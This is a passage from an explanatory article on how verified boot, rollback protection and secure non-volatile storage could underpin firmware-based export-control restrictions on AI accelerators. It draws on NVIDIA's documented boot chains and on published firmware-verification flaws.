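# Verified boot, rollback protection and secure non-volatile storage as the basis for firmware controls on AI chips

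## What firmware controls and why three protections are needed

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic used in artificial intelligence. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU) that NVIDIA sells to data centres. Small control processors inside the chip run its firmware, the low-level software that starts the accelerator when the power comes on and manages its hardware. This software is usually stored in a memory chip on the same board. It sets the clock speed and voltage, prepares the memory, opens the links to neighbouring accelerators and helps to schedule work from the host computer. The manufacturer routinely replaces it with updated versions to fix faults.

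This makes firmware a convenient place to put a rule. Code that sets the clock speed can also cap it, and code that starts the computing units can leave them off. In 2021 NVIDIA limited cryptocurrency mining on some of its gaming GPUs with the help of firmware. Proposals for AI accelerators go much further. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) develops a version of offline licensing, in which a chip stops computing unless its owner supplies it with signed, limited permissions from a regulator. The whole mechanism would be delivered by a firmware update. The aim is to enforce export controls by making smuggled or stolen accelerators useless once their permissions run out.

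The chips already count much of what such a rule would have to measure. NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU, has counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic to other chips, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty proposed mechanisms. But Ansari rates these counters the weakest basis for metering against a determined opponent, because they were designed for debugging and are accessible through firmware interfaces. Whoever chooses the firmware may therefore control these measurements as well as the rule.

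The rule is only a few instructions in a file on a board that the owner has bought. It binds the owner only while the owner cannot replace that file.

### Hashes, signatures and keys

A chip uses hash functions and digital signatures to tell the manufacturer's firmware from anyone else's. A hash function turns a file of any length into a fixed-length number, called a hash, that serves as the file's fingerprint. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a very different one. A digital signature depends on a pair of linked numbers, called the private key and the public key. The holder of the private key keeps it secret and uses it to sign files. Anyone may know the public key, which can be used to check signatures but not to create them.

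A toy version fits in a few lines. Suppose the firmware consists of the single instruction "clock limit 1400", and the hash is simply the sum of the digits, which is 5. The manufacturer's private key is the number 7, and its public key is the pair 3 and 33. To sign the file, the manufacturer raises the hash to the power 7 and keeps the remainder after division by 33:

5⁷ = 78,125 = 33 × 2,367 + 14

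The signature is 14, and it travels with the file. The chip has only the public key. It adds up the digits of the file it has received, gets 5, and then raises the signature to the power 3:

14³ = 2,744 = 33 × 83 + 5

The two fives match, so the chip accepts the file. If someone edits the limit to 1800, the digits add up to 9 but the signature still gives 5, so the chip rejects the file. The chip would accept the edited file only with a signature that gives 9, and producing that signature requires the private key.

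The toy is easy to cheat. The digits of 2300 also add up to 5, so the old signature would pass with that higher limit. Real hash functions make such coincidences infeasible to find, and nobody has yet published two different files with the same hash under the widely used SHA-256. Anyone who notices that 33 is 3 × 11 can also work out the toy's private key, because the manufacturer had to pick 7 so that 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 after division by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 20. In RSA, the signature system that the toy imitates, the number in place of 33 commonly has more than 600 digits, and no known method can factor it on present computers in any useful time.

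The chip can check a signature without storing a secret, but it must prevent its owner from replacing the public key. Otherwise, the owner could install their own public key and sign altered firmware with the matching private key, and the firmware would pass every check. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a later design that moves the checks out of firmware and into thousands of small circuits. It would wire the public key into the chip because a key written after manufacture leaves more room for accidental or deliberate misconfiguration.

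One piece of software can check another, but the first check has to rely on something that nothing else checks. Engineers call this the root of trust. It is the hardware and unchangeable code that every later check depends on, and it normally includes the boot ROM, the first code a chip runs, which the manufacturer fixes in the silicon.

A valid signature shows who released a file and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the file is the newest release or free of bugs.

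### The owner as the adversary

Signature checks on firmware usually serve the owner, who, like the manufacturer, wants to keep intruders out. Malicious firmware that an intruder plants in a server can survive a complete reinstallation of the ordinary software, but a chip that runs only the manufacturer's firmware blocks it. Google, for example, uses hardware of this type to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, according to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington.

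A firmware restriction has to hold even against the person who bought the chip. In computer security, an "adversary" is anyone who tries to get round a mechanism. CNAS explicitly adopts this usage, so the word covers a company dodging a regulation as well as a hostile state.

The owner is much better placed to attack the chip than an intruder, who typically works from a distance and has to avoid notice. The owner can keep the chip on a bench indefinitely, control its power supply, unsolder the memory beside it and rewrite the contents, and sacrifice a few accelerators to learn how the rest work. The owner can also disconnect the chip from the network. Petrie's 2025 paper therefore rejects a remote "off" command, which would never reach a shielded chip in an unknown place, and instead has the chip stop unless it receives fresh permission. Updates are also harder to rely on, because most owners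 want security patches but this owner will put off a patch that closes a loophole in a restriction.

Some consumer devices already restrict what their users can do. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) cites the iPhone, which blocks unauthorised applications, and video games, many of which use a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating. These examples show that the approach can work on a mass-market product, but they are weaker evidence about accelerators. Unrestricted use of several thousand data-centre GPUs is worth far more than a win at a video game and would justify a far more expensive attack. Both CNAS papers warn that commercial versions of these mechanisms do not typically defend against a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

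The proposals differ on how capable an owner to plan for. Petrie (2025) takes the main opponent to be a clandestine project with about a billion dollars trying to unlock 10,000 chips or more, and treats a state that attacks its chips openly as the harder case. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, want protection against well-resourced attackers, "potentially up to and including state-level actors". Ansari would settle for hardware that shows inspectors signs of tampering, an approach modeled on nuclear inspections, and thinks absolute tamper-proofing is the wrong standard.

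Petrie's 2024 paper prioritizes attacks that an owner could apply cheaply to thousands of chips. A laboratory procedure that unlocks one accelerator a week does limited harm to an export control, but a file that unlocks any accelerator it is loaded onto makes the control ineffective. Verified boot, rollback protection and secure storage protect against such files.

### A restricted chip with one protection missing

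Suppose version 12 of an accelerator's firmware keeps a running total of the hours of computing used and halts the chip when the total reaches 1,000. Version 11, which the manufacturer also signed, has no limit. The owner has used all 1,000 hours and wants more.

Verified boot is a start-up process that runs only firmware with a valid signature. Without it, the chip's owner can delete the comparison with 1,000 from version 12 and write the modified firmware back to the board. A check for outdated versions won't detect the change, because the file is still numbered 12. The protected memory still holds the total of 1,000, but the firmware no longer checks it.

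Verified boot blocks edited firmware, but it doesn't stop the owner from installing an unmodified copy of version 11 found in an archive or on an older board. The chip accepts that copy because its signature is genuine. To prevent this, the chip needs rollback protection, which stores a minimum firmware version in hardware and refuses any signed firmware below it. That minimum can be raised but never lowered. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) discusses the same problem for a different rule, under which firmware would record traces of large training runs for an inspector to examine later. It notes that chips might need rollback protection if the manufacturer had ever signed a version without the logging. Because an owner could also install the logging firmware just before the inspection, the paper suggests attestation well ahead of the visit, in which the chip signs a report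 stating its identity and which firmware it is running.

With both protections in place, the owner can run only version 12, exactly as the manufacturer wrote it. But the owner can still try to change the total. If the chip keeps the total in ordinary flash memory, the owner can copy that memory on the first day, when the total is 0, and write the copy back after hour 1,000. Version 12 then reads a 0 and allows another 1,000 hours, and the owner can repeat this forever. Petrie (2024) points out that signing the record would not help, because the chip really did sign the old record and that signature is still valid. This attack is called a replay, which means presenting an old, once valid message or memory state as if it were current. Only secure non-volatile storage stops it, because this memory keeps its contents without power and the owner cannot freely change it.

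Each protection closes a separate route, but the three also depend on one another. Rollback protection needs secure storage because the minimum firmware version is itself a stored record, and an owner who could reset it to zero could go back to version 11. It also needs verified boot because the version number is part of the firmware file, and without a signature over the whole file the owner could relabel version 11 as version 13. Verified boot in turn needs a public key that the owner cannot overwrite. Secure storage needs verified boot because altered firmware could ignore what the storage holds.

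A chip with no room for a protected usage record could instead ask the regulator for permission at every start, with a random number in each request so that the owner could not reuse an old response. Petrie offers this as a fallback, though it makes the system more complicated. The chip would still need the minimum firmware version to be stored where it survives a loss of power and the owner cannot change it.

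### Where the proposal came from

The Chinchilla paper discussed writing rules for AI into firmware in March 2023, before there was official interest in the idea. That October, the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls on advanced chips through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In the same document, the bureau asked the public for technical solutions that could earn a chip an exemption. It requested specific proposals "that would be difficult to circumvent", with their costs and timelines.

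In that request, the Bureau of Industry and Security sought a way to let customers have accelerators without letting them connect large numbers of them to train large models. Its example was a set of up to 256 accelerators, with data entering or leaving the set limited to one gigabyte per second. The devices might identify themselves to each other with signatures, each using a private key inside a tamperproof root of trust. The request did not cover expiring permissions.

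In January 2024, the research organisation RAND published a study of such mechanisms by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, and CNAS published *Secure, Governable Chips*. Both described offline licensing. CNAS outlined a hardened security module that would stop a chip from working unless it had valid, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current licence. It estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to achieve adequate hardware security, and suggested that early versions could go out sooner as firmware updates to exported chips.

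In April 2024, Petrie examined what the simplest version of that last possibility would require of existing chips. It would need "firmware verification, firmware rollback protection, and secure non-volatile memory", which Petrie describes as relatively common features. For chips that have them, Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six, with deployment within a year.

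These figures come from a design on paper, which its author describes as an opinionated best guess. Public documentation on the security of AI chips is sparse. The case that the H100 qualifies depends on a short passage in an NVIDIA product brief that mentions code authentication and rollback protection. Petrie reasonably infers from the rollback protection that the chip has secure memory, but could not tell how much of it is free for recording used licences. By September 2025 Petrie was warning that firmware-based mechanisms could be defeated by sophisticated physical attacks on a single point of failure, and proposing the wired-in circuits instead. In April 2026 Ansari still classed on-chip metering of computation, which any usage limit needs in some form, as requiring research and development.

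## How verified boot refuses unsigned firmware

When an accelerator powers on, its working memory is empty and no firmware is running. One of its control processors starts by running the boot ROM. Everything that runs after that must first pass a check by the boot ROM or by code that has already passed one.

### A boot step by step

The boot ROM needs the manufacturer's public key to check a signature. It may read the whole key from fuses, which are on-chip bits that the manufacturer can set once and nobody can reset by normal means. Because fuses take up space on the chip, many chips store only a hash of the key in them and keep the key itself with the firmware. A 3,072-bit RSA key takes 384 bytes, while its SHA-384 hash takes 48. The boot ROM hashes the key supplied with the firmware and compares the result with the hash in the fuses. If an owner substitutes their own key, the hashes don't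 match and the check fails.

The boot ROM then copies the firmware into memory inside the chip and hashes the copy. The chip checks the same copy that it is going to run and locks that copy against changes. If it instead read the flash memory on the board once to hash the firmware and again to run it, an owner could replace the flash with a small device that supplies genuine firmware on the first read and edited firmware on the second.

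The whole test fits on one line:

Run m only if H(K) = F and Verify(K, H(m), s) = valid

Here m is the copied firmware, s is its signature, K is the public key that came with it, H is the hash function and F is the hash in the fuses. Verify is the signature check from the toy example with the clock limit. Rollback protection adds a condition on the version number.

If the test succeeds, the boot ROM starts the firmware, which applies a similar test to the next piece of firmware, and so on. Engineers call this sequence a chain of trust. Only the first test needs fuses or a key in the boot ROM, because each later stage can carry the next key inside its own signed code. A flaw in one stage exposes every stage after it, because an owner who takes control of an early stage can have it skip the remaining checks.

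If the test fails, the boot ROM doesn't start the file. Depending on the design, the chip may halt, try a backup copy, or wait in a recovery mode for someone to send valid firmware over a cable. A firmware restriction works only if the chip stays unusable until it has a valid file, but then a botched update can disable a customer's accelerator. Manufacturers therefore want a recovery mode, which has to check firmware as strictly as the ordinary boot does.

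### NVIDIA's chain on Hopper and Blackwell

On NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, and on the Blackwell generation that followed, the first link in the boot chain is the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), a small processor on the GPU die with its own boot ROM. The FSP starts as soon as the GPU has power, without waiting for the host computer, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*. It has finished its own secure boot by the time the host loads the GPU driver, the program the operating system uses to control the GPU.

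The driver then sends the FSP a single message containing the memory address of the next piece of firmware, the FMC, along with a SHA-384 hash, a public key and a signature. According to the documentation, the signature uses RSA-3K, meaning RSA with a 3,072-bit key. The FSP checks the FMC and runs it. The FMC then checks and starts GSP-RM, the resource manager that runs on another processor inside the GPU and handles much of the GPU's initialization and control. Finally, the FSP reports success or an error to the driver.

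Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the boot process in more detail by intercepting the driver's messages on an H100 server and comparing them with NVIDIA's patents. The driver places both firmware images in unprotected system memory. The FSP copies the FMC from there and verifies its signature. The FMC then reserves memory on the GPU, copies GSP-RM into it, and validates GSP-RM before starting it. Gu and colleagues expand FMC as "First Mutable Code", which fits its role better than the kernel documentation's "Falcon Microcontroller".

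| Stage on Hopper | Where it comes from | What checks it |
|---|---|---|
| FSP boot ROM | The silicon | Nothing |
| FSP firmware | Flash memory on the board | FSP boot ROM, and a separate security chip if the board has one |
| FMC | Driver files on the host | FSP |
| GSP-RM | Driver files on the host | FMC |

Much of the firmware that could carry a restriction therefore comes from the host's disk each time the driver starts the GPU. NVIDIA bundles this firmware with driver releases, which makes updates easy. But the owner can give the chip a different file without modifying the hardware, and the chip's only defence is to refuse to run it.

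The NVIDIA white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that the GPU executes only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and that hardware prevents changes to the loaded firmware until the next reset.

Ampere, the generation before Hopper, needed more steps. Its small control processors, called Falcons, can run code at several levels of privilege. Code at the highest level, Heavy Secure, can access nearly everything on the chip, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*. The driver loads a Heavy Secure program called Booter onto SEC2, the GPU's security processor. The boot ROM verifies Booter, which then verifies and starts GSP-RM.

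Before that, the driver has to run another Heavy Secure program, FWSEC, which sets aside a write-protected region of memory. The driver extracts FWSEC from the VBIOS, the start-up firmware in a memory chip on the graphics board. *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, shows space for several RSA-3K signatures next to the program. On Hopper, the driver makes one exchange with the FSP instead of handling both programs. This is probably more secure as well as more convenient, since each highly privileged program that accepts input from the host is another place for a bug.

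Public descriptions of Blackwell's boot sequence are not fully consistent. The kernel documentation describes the same sequence as Hopper's, with no role for SEC2. Gu and colleagues infer from the driver code that Blackwell GPUs can also start the GPU System Processor through SEC2, in a similar way.

The signatures differ too. In a message to the Linux kernel mailing list, NVIDIA developer Tabi (2026) listed the key and signature sizes in the firmware files. Hopper's GH100 has a 384-byte key and a 384-byte signature, as RSA-3K requires. Blackwell's GB100 and GB202 have a 97-byte key and a 96-byte signature, which are too short for RSA-3K. Those sizes match ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature scheme, on the P-384 curve, though Tabi doesn't name the algorithm. Another chip on the list, GB10B, has the same sizes as Hopper.

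### What ties the public key to the chip

The FSP gets the public key it uses from the driver, which runs on the owner's computer. The driver reads the hash, the public key and the signature from the same firmware file and checks only their lengths (NVIDIA, 2026). According to the kernel documentation, the FSP then verifies the signature against the key and hash that the driver supplied. If this were the FSP's only check, it would accept an edited FMC that the owner had signed with their own key.

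Public documents don't describe the first half of the formula, H(K) = F, for the FSP's check. The FSP has to compare the driver's key with something that the owner cannot change. NVIDIA almost certainly makes it do so, because otherwise the white paper's statement that only NVIDIA-signed firmware runs would be false. The white paper mentions a "key fused onto the GPU" in connection with both the GPU's identity and the trustworthiness of its firmware. But the fused key that Gu and colleagues describe is a private key that the GPU uses to prove its identity, not to recognise NVIDIA's signature on a file.

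In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), an earlier version of their study, Gu, Valdez and colleagues suggest that the public key for SEC2's firmware may be in the hardware or in write-once memory, but they label this as speculation.

NVIDIA is more open about Jetson, its line of small computers for robots and other devices. According to NVIDIA's developer guide, Jetson's boot ROM authenticates the boot code using keys in write-once fuses. NVIDIA's *Factory Secure Key Provisioning* describes an earlier step, when the device maker encrypts the fuse data on its way to the chip because the factory floor may not be secure. So NVIDIA has long known how to tie a key to a chip. For Hopper and Blackwell, however, it has not disclosed where the reference value is, how many keys the FSP accepts, or whether an update can change them.

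A regulator would need those answers before relying on the chain. Nobody can replace the reference value after manufacture if it is in the boot ROM, but if it is in the FSP's firmware, NVIDIA can change it with an update, and its security depends on the previous check in the chain. A laboratory with an H100 could test whether the comparison exists by signing a harmless altered FMC with its own key and seeing whether the FSP returns an error, though this wouldn't reveal where the reference value is.

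### A security chip on the board

Some NVIDIA boards also carry a separate security chip, which NVIDIA calls the external root of trust. Gu and colleagues identify it as Microchip's CEC1736. In a 2024 thread on NVIDIA's developer forum (*Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*), an NVIDIA engineer explained that the external chip starts first, then checks and loads the FSP's firmware, and that the FSP's boot ROM checks that firmware again.

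The engineer considered the external chip the more fundamental of the two because it "kicks everything off". It controls the board's flash memory and authorises updates to it. It can also report on the flash contents to a management computer without going through the host's operating system, which is useful to a data-centre operator worried about an intruder.

The on-die check is the more important defense against the owner. The external chip communicates with the GPU over connections on the circuit board, which someone with tools can reach, and the engineer's outline of the chain includes the chip only "if present". The FSP's boot ROM is inside the GPU package, and an owner cannot remove it without destroying the product.

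The external chip also doesn't check every firmware file. It checks the contents of the flash, but the FMC and GSP-RM come from the host's disk. If a restriction were in GSP-RM, the external chip would protect it only indirectly, by making sure that the FSP's firmware is genuine. An owner who wanted to replace GSP-RM would still have to get past the on-die chain.

### Measured boot and attestation

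Many chips combine verified boot, which decides whether firmware may run, with measured boot, which records what ran. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next and adds the hash to a protected register before handing over control. Measured boot doesn't block any firmware, so a chip that uses it without verified boot can record the hash of malicious firmware and still run it.

Firmware cannot simply overwrite the register. It can only extend it, which means combining the old value with the new measurement:

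new value = H(old value, H(m))

Suppose an edited FMC runs and then adds the genuine FMC's hash to the register to conceal the edit. The register's new value still depends on its previous value, which reflects the edited FMC. To reach the expected value, the edited firmware would need to find an input that hashes to exactly that value, which is infeasible. The register clears only when the chip resets.

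Attestation lets another person or program, called the verifier, read the chip's recorded measurements. The verifier typically sends a random number so that the chip cannot replay an old answer. The chip combines that number with its measurements, signs the result with a private key that it never releases, and returns a report with certificates showing that the key belongs to a genuine device. The verifier then compares the measurements with a list of acceptable ones.

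The H100's attestation report has room for 64 measurements. Gu and colleagues traced how the GPU signs it. NVIDIA burns a different secret into each GPU's fuses during manufacture. The GPU combines this secret with measurements of specific firmware to produce an attestation key, which it uses to sign the report. A chain of five certificates links that key to NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier supplies its own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also checks with an NVIDIA online service whether any certificate has been revoked. Finally, it compares the report with NVIDIA's reference measurements for that version of the driver and VBIOS, which it downloads, and the GPU fails if any measurement doesn't match.

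Sources differ on which part of the GPU does the signing. Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA attributes attestation to the FSP in a conference talk but to SEC2 in its patents. The engineer on the forum placed it in a partition of the GPU System Processor. Gu and colleagues consider the choice between the FSP and SEC2 unimportant for security because both are inside the trusted part of the chip. That is reasonable for a cloud customer, but an outside inspector would still want to know which code can access the key.

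Attestation can also catch outdated or faulty firmware that still has a valid signature, as Gu and colleagues note in the 2025 version of their study. For example, a verifier can reject a version that NVIDIA signed last year but has since found to be faulty.

But attestation doesn't stop the chip from computing. NVIDIA built its attestation for cloud customers who want to protect their data from the server's owner. The customer's software requests the report, and the customer then decides whether to mark the GPU as ready for work. An owner who wants to evade a restriction would also be the one checking the report, and could ignore a bad result. To constrain the owner, the verifier has to control something the owner needs. For example, a regulator could refuse to issue a new licence until the chip sends a satisfactory report.

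### Replacing keys and algorithms

A manufacturer may need to stop using a signing key, for instance because someone has stolen it. If the chip recognises only one key, the manufacturer cannot replace it. A common design therefore has fuses for the hashes of several public keys, plus a revocation fuse for each key. To retire a key, the manufacturer releases firmware signed with another one, and that firmware sets the old key's revocation fuse. The boot ROM then refuses the old key permanently. The number of possible replacements depends on how many keys the designers allowed for.

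This works only if the owner installs the update. An owner who stays on old firmware to escape a restriction also keeps the revocation fuse from changing. If the owner also obtained the stolen key, that chip would accept any firmware they signed with it. The revocation checks that Gu and colleagues describe run in the verifier, so they can lead a customer or regulator to reject the GPU's report, but they don't change which firmware the GPU accepts.

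Quantum computers are a more distant threat, but boot ROM designers have to plan for them years in advance. A sufficiently large quantum computer could work out a private key from an RSA or elliptic-curve public key. No such machine exists today, but anyone who built one could sign firmware that every chip relying on those systems would accept. Firmware that runs after the boot ROM can adopt a new signature system through an update, but the boot ROM will use the same one for as long as the chip exists.

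The US National Security Agency's 2022 guidance for national security systems, CNSA 2.0, told suppliers to begin moving firmware signatures to quantum-resistant schemes immediately and to use them exclusively by 2030. It recommended LMS and XMSS for firmware, because their security rests only on hash functions. Each LMS or XMSS private key consists of a limited number of one-time keys, and the signer has to track which have been used, because using one twice can let an attacker forge signatures. ML-DSA, a general-purpose scheme that the US standards institute NIST approved in 2024, doesn't require this tracking.

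Both approaches need more space. A signature under the strongest version of ML-DSA takes 4,627 bytes, but NVIDIA's current Linux driver allows at most 384 bytes each for the FMC's signature and public key. NVIDIA could change the format of the message that carries them, as it has between generations. Hubbard (2025), another NVIDIA developer, confirmed on the kernel mailing list that Hopper uses version 1 and Blackwell's GB202 uses version 2. But a longer message would protect only the FSP's check of the FMC. The FSP's boot ROM would still check the FSP's own firmware with whatever signature system NVIDIA built into it, and NVIDIA hasn't published which one it used.

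A chip can also require two valid signatures, one conventional and one quantum-resistant, before it runs firmware, so that an attacker would have to break both. This is probably less urgent than finding ordinary bugs if a restriction needs to last five years, but if it is supposed to hold for the life of the hardware, designers have to decide before production whether to require both signatures.

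### How verification has failed in practice

Researchers have repeatedly got past firmware checks without stealing a signing key or breaking RSA. Some used physical interference to make a processor skip an instruction, while others only had to exploit a mistake in the checking code.

One such mistake was in Supermicro servers. Their motherboards contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators install firmware and control the power remotely. NVIDIA's security researchers reported a flaw in how the controller validated its own firmware updates, and Supermicro fixed it in January 2025. In September, the security firm Binarly disclosed a way to bypass the fix and a second, similar flaw.

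The checking code relied on a table inside the uploaded file to find the regions the signature covered. By altering the table, an attacker could make the code check genuine data while the controller installed something else. The flaws affected a range of Supermicro motherboards, and the company issued new firmware for them.

AMD used an unsafe hash to check updates to its processors' microcode, the low-level instructions that control how a processor carries out some of its operations. Each update includes its own public key, which the processor hashes and compares with a stored value, much as in the first half of the formula. In early 2025, Google's security team disclosed that AMD's hash function protects against forgery only while the function's own key is secret, and that AMD had used the same key across several generations of processors. Once the researchers knew that key, they could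 create a different public key that passed the comparison, just as 1400 and 2300 gave the same sum in the toy hash, and sign their own microcode.

The flaw affected AMD's Zen processors from the first generation to the fourth, and AMD later added the fifth to the list of those affected. AMD replaced the function through firmware updates, which also put the new check in place before the main processor cores could load any microcode. Exploiting the flaw requires administrator access, which gives some protection to a company defending its own servers. But the owner of a restricted chip already has that access and can decline the update.

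The case of the Tegra X1, an NVIDIA processor best known for its use in the Nintendo Switch, is worse because the error was in the boot ROM. In April 2018, the researcher Kate Temkin and colleagues disclosed that the chip's USB recovery mode did not properly limit the length of a request. Someone connected by USB cable could overwrite part of the chip's memory and run their own code before the boot ROM had checked any signature. Several earlier Tegra chips had the same flaw.

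No update could repair the devices already sold. NVIDIA could correct chips still in the factory by storing small boot ROM patches in fuses, and later versions of the processor did not have the flaw. But manufacturers lock the fuses before a product ships. NVIDIA's Jetson guide describes one such lock, a production-mode fuse that blocks further requests to write fuses. This kind of lock prevents an owner from tampering with the keys, but it also prevents the manufacturer from fixing the ROM.

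NVIDIA now writes some of this code in SPARK, a programming language with tools that can formally prove that a program is free of certain errors and meets its specification. According to *NVIDIA Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era*, a case study by AdaCore, which sells those tools, NVIDIA uses them on its root-of-trust software. Such a proof should catch an unchecked length like the one in the Tegra X1. It might not have caught AMD's error, because a program can meet its specification even when the specification calls for the wrong hash function.

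## How rollback protection refuses old firmware

A digital signature doesn't expire, so after a manufacturer releases firmware that fixes a bug, the faulty version still passes the signature check on every chip that accepts the manufacturer's key. NVIDIA's *Ratcheting*, a page in the documentation for its vehicle computers, gives this as the reason for a separate version check.

Rollback protection uses a single stored number to block every release with a lower version number. The manufacturer could instead revoke the signing key, but that would also block every good release signed with it. An expiry date in each file would need a clock that the owner couldn't set back. A list of forbidden files would work, but it would grow with every bug.

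### The version rule

Firmware usually carries a release number, which changes with every release, and a separate security version, which the manufacturer raises only to block all older firmware. NVIDIA calls the security version the software ratchet version and decides whether to raise the required level based on how serious a flaw is.

Suppose the accelerator from the earlier example, whose release 12 introduced a limit of 1,000 hours, has a minimum firmware version of 5, which refers to the security version.

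| Release | What it changes | Security version | With a minimum of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Has no usage limit | 4 | Does not run |
| 12 | Adds the 1,000-hour limit | 5 | Runs |
| 13 | Speeds up memory | 5 | Runs |
| 14 | Fixes a bug that let owners skip the limit | 6 | Runs |

An owner who finds release 13 unstable can go back to release 12 because both have security version 5, but nobody can take this chip back to release 11.

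The rule adds one condition to the test for verified boot:

Run m only if H(K) = F and Verify(K, H(m), s) = valid and v ≥ M

Here v is the security version in the firmware file, and M is the minimum version stored in the hardware. NVIDIA puts v in a signed header at the start of the file, so the chip can read it before running any of the file's code.

### NVIDIA's two sets of fuses

NVIDIA has published few details of rollback protection on its data-centre GPUs, but it describes the mechanism at length for DRIVE OS, the software it supplies for computers in cars. On these chips the minimum is the sum of two numbers:

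M = factory value + field value

The boot ROM first loads firmware that NVIDIA calls MB1. The factory value for MB1 has 7 bits and ranges from 0 to 127. NVIDIA sets these fuses on its production line, and software cannot change them afterwards. The field value has 32 bits and ranges from 0 to 32, because each set bit adds one. The chip's boot software can raise the field value after the sale.

A chip with a factory value of 3 and a field value of 2 has a minimum security version of 5. It refuses firmware with version 4 and runs versions 5 and 6. If it is running version 6, NVIDIA recommends raising the minimum to 6, which uses one more field bit and leaves 29 unused.

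Splitting the number saves space in the field fuses. NVIDIA could build next year's chips with a factory value of 6, which would give them the same minimum as the updated older chip and leave all 32 field steps available. At two raises a year, 32 steps would last 16 years.

Like NVIDIA's GPUs, the chip also has Falcon control processors, which have fewer bits for recording the minimum firmware version. The video decoder's firmware, for example, has a 2-bit factory value and 16 bits that can be set in the field, so its minimum version can never exceed 19.

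### Who makes the comparison

Two pieces of code can check the version. In a loader check, the code that starts the firmware first compares the firmware's version number with the fuses. In a self-check, the firmware starts running and then compares its own number with the fuses. NVIDIA uses both for its own firmware on the vehicle chips. The boot ROM checks MB1 before starting it, and MB1 then checks itself.

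A self-check is much weaker than a loader check against an owner who wants to run old firmware. If the manufacturer added the self-check in release 12, release 11 doesn't contain it and will run without comparing anything. A release with the self-check might still have a bug that the owner can exploit before the check runs. A loader check avoids both problems because none of the old code runs. NVIDIA's vehicle documentation lists the loader check for Falcon firmware as "to be determined", so that firmware may rely on the self-check alone.

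After a failed check, the vehicle chip either tries a second copy of its firmware or enters recovery mode, depending on its settings and which stage detected the problem. Recovery mode has to apply the same minimum firmware version.

### When the minimum goes up

Installing new firmware doesn't raise the minimum immediately. On the vehicle chips, the new MB1 starts first and passes its security version to a later boot program, which compares it with the fuses. If the new version is higher, the boot program can set more field bits. If a release fails before this step, the old minimum stays in place, so the previous release will still run.

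The boot program also checks the firmware that isn't running. Each device has two complete boot chains, A and B, so that it can start from one if the other fails. NVIDIA raises the minimum only to the lower of their two security versions. Suppose chain A has release 14, with security version 6, and chain B still has release 13, with version 5. Raising the minimum to 6 would prevent chain B from booting, so a fault in chain A could disable the device. The minimum stays at 5 until chain B also has version 6.

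That is sensible for a car, but the owner of a restricted accelerator could abuse it. The owner could keep the minimum at 5 indefinitely by updating only chain A, and return to release 13 and its bug at any time. To enforce a restriction, a designer would have to make the update replace both copies or accept that the backup might stop working.

The boot program also checks two supply voltages and the chip's temperature before it sets any fuses. If any of these is out of range, it starts the device without setting the fuses and tries again at the next boot. An owner with the chip on a test bench might be able to prevent the fuses from ever being set by keeping a voltage out of range at every start. Firmware for a restricted accelerator could refuse to do any computing until the fuses are set, but then a weak power supply could stop an honest customer's work.

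All of this happens only if the device's maker has set an opt-in fuse. NVIDIA's *Rollback Protection* confirms that automatic raising is off by default on its Jetson computers. On the vehicle chips, NVIDIA says that only software enforces the check of the opt-in fuse. Verified boot can stop an owner from editing that software, but the owner might not need to edit it if the fuse was never set. To restrict accelerators this way, the manufacturer would have to set the fuse before selling the chip.

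### Raising the minimum too far

Because nobody can lower the minimum, someone who raises it too far can make a chip unusable. On the vehicle chip with a factory value of 3, malware that could set fuses might set all 32 bits in the field and raise the minimum to 35. If the newest release has security version 6, no existing firmware would then run.

NVIDIA could restore the device by signing a release with security version 35, if the recovery mode still worked. But the chip would have no field bits left, so NVIDIA could never again block a flawed release on it.

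NVIDIA calls this attack "malicious over-ratcheting". If the device's maker has set a security-mode fuse, the boot program disables fuse programming before it hands control to the operating system, so malware that gets in later, through an app or a network connection, cannot change the fuses.

Rollback protection doesn't protect against whoever signs the firmware. A thief with the signing key could release firmware that sets every bit in the minimum-version field and then halts. An employee could also mistakenly enter 35 instead of 5 as the security version. Devices that installed that release would keep running, but once they raised their minimum version to 35, they would refuse the next correctly numbered release. On a large fleet of accelerators, that mistake would be far more expensive than malware on one machine, so the security version deserves as much scrutiny before signing as the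 code.

### Protecting many files with one number

An accelerator runs several pieces of firmware, and each may need its own minimum version. Jetson processors don't have enough fuses to store them all, so a signed configuration file called MB1-BCT lists the minimum for each later piece of firmware, and the fuses store only the minimum version of MB1-BCT itself. Four groups of 32 fuses allow that minimum to be raised 128 times.

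In NVIDIA's example, the list requires version 3 of UEFI, the firmware that starts the operating system, but someone installs version 1. At the next start, the boot software reports the mismatch, giving both version numbers, and stops.

An owner might try to get round this by also restoring an older MB1-BCT that required only version 0 of UEFI. The fuses prevent this only if the manufacturer gave the newer MB1-BCT a higher security version and the chip has raised its minimum to match. To block an old UEFI, the manufacturer therefore has to raise both the UEFI version that the MB1-BCT requires and the security version of the MB1-BCT itself.

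The owner must also be unable to edit the list. Without verified boot, the owner could change the 3 in the list to a 0. NVIDIA allows some of these version checks to run without verified boot but strongly recommends turning it on.

### What is known about data-centre GPUs

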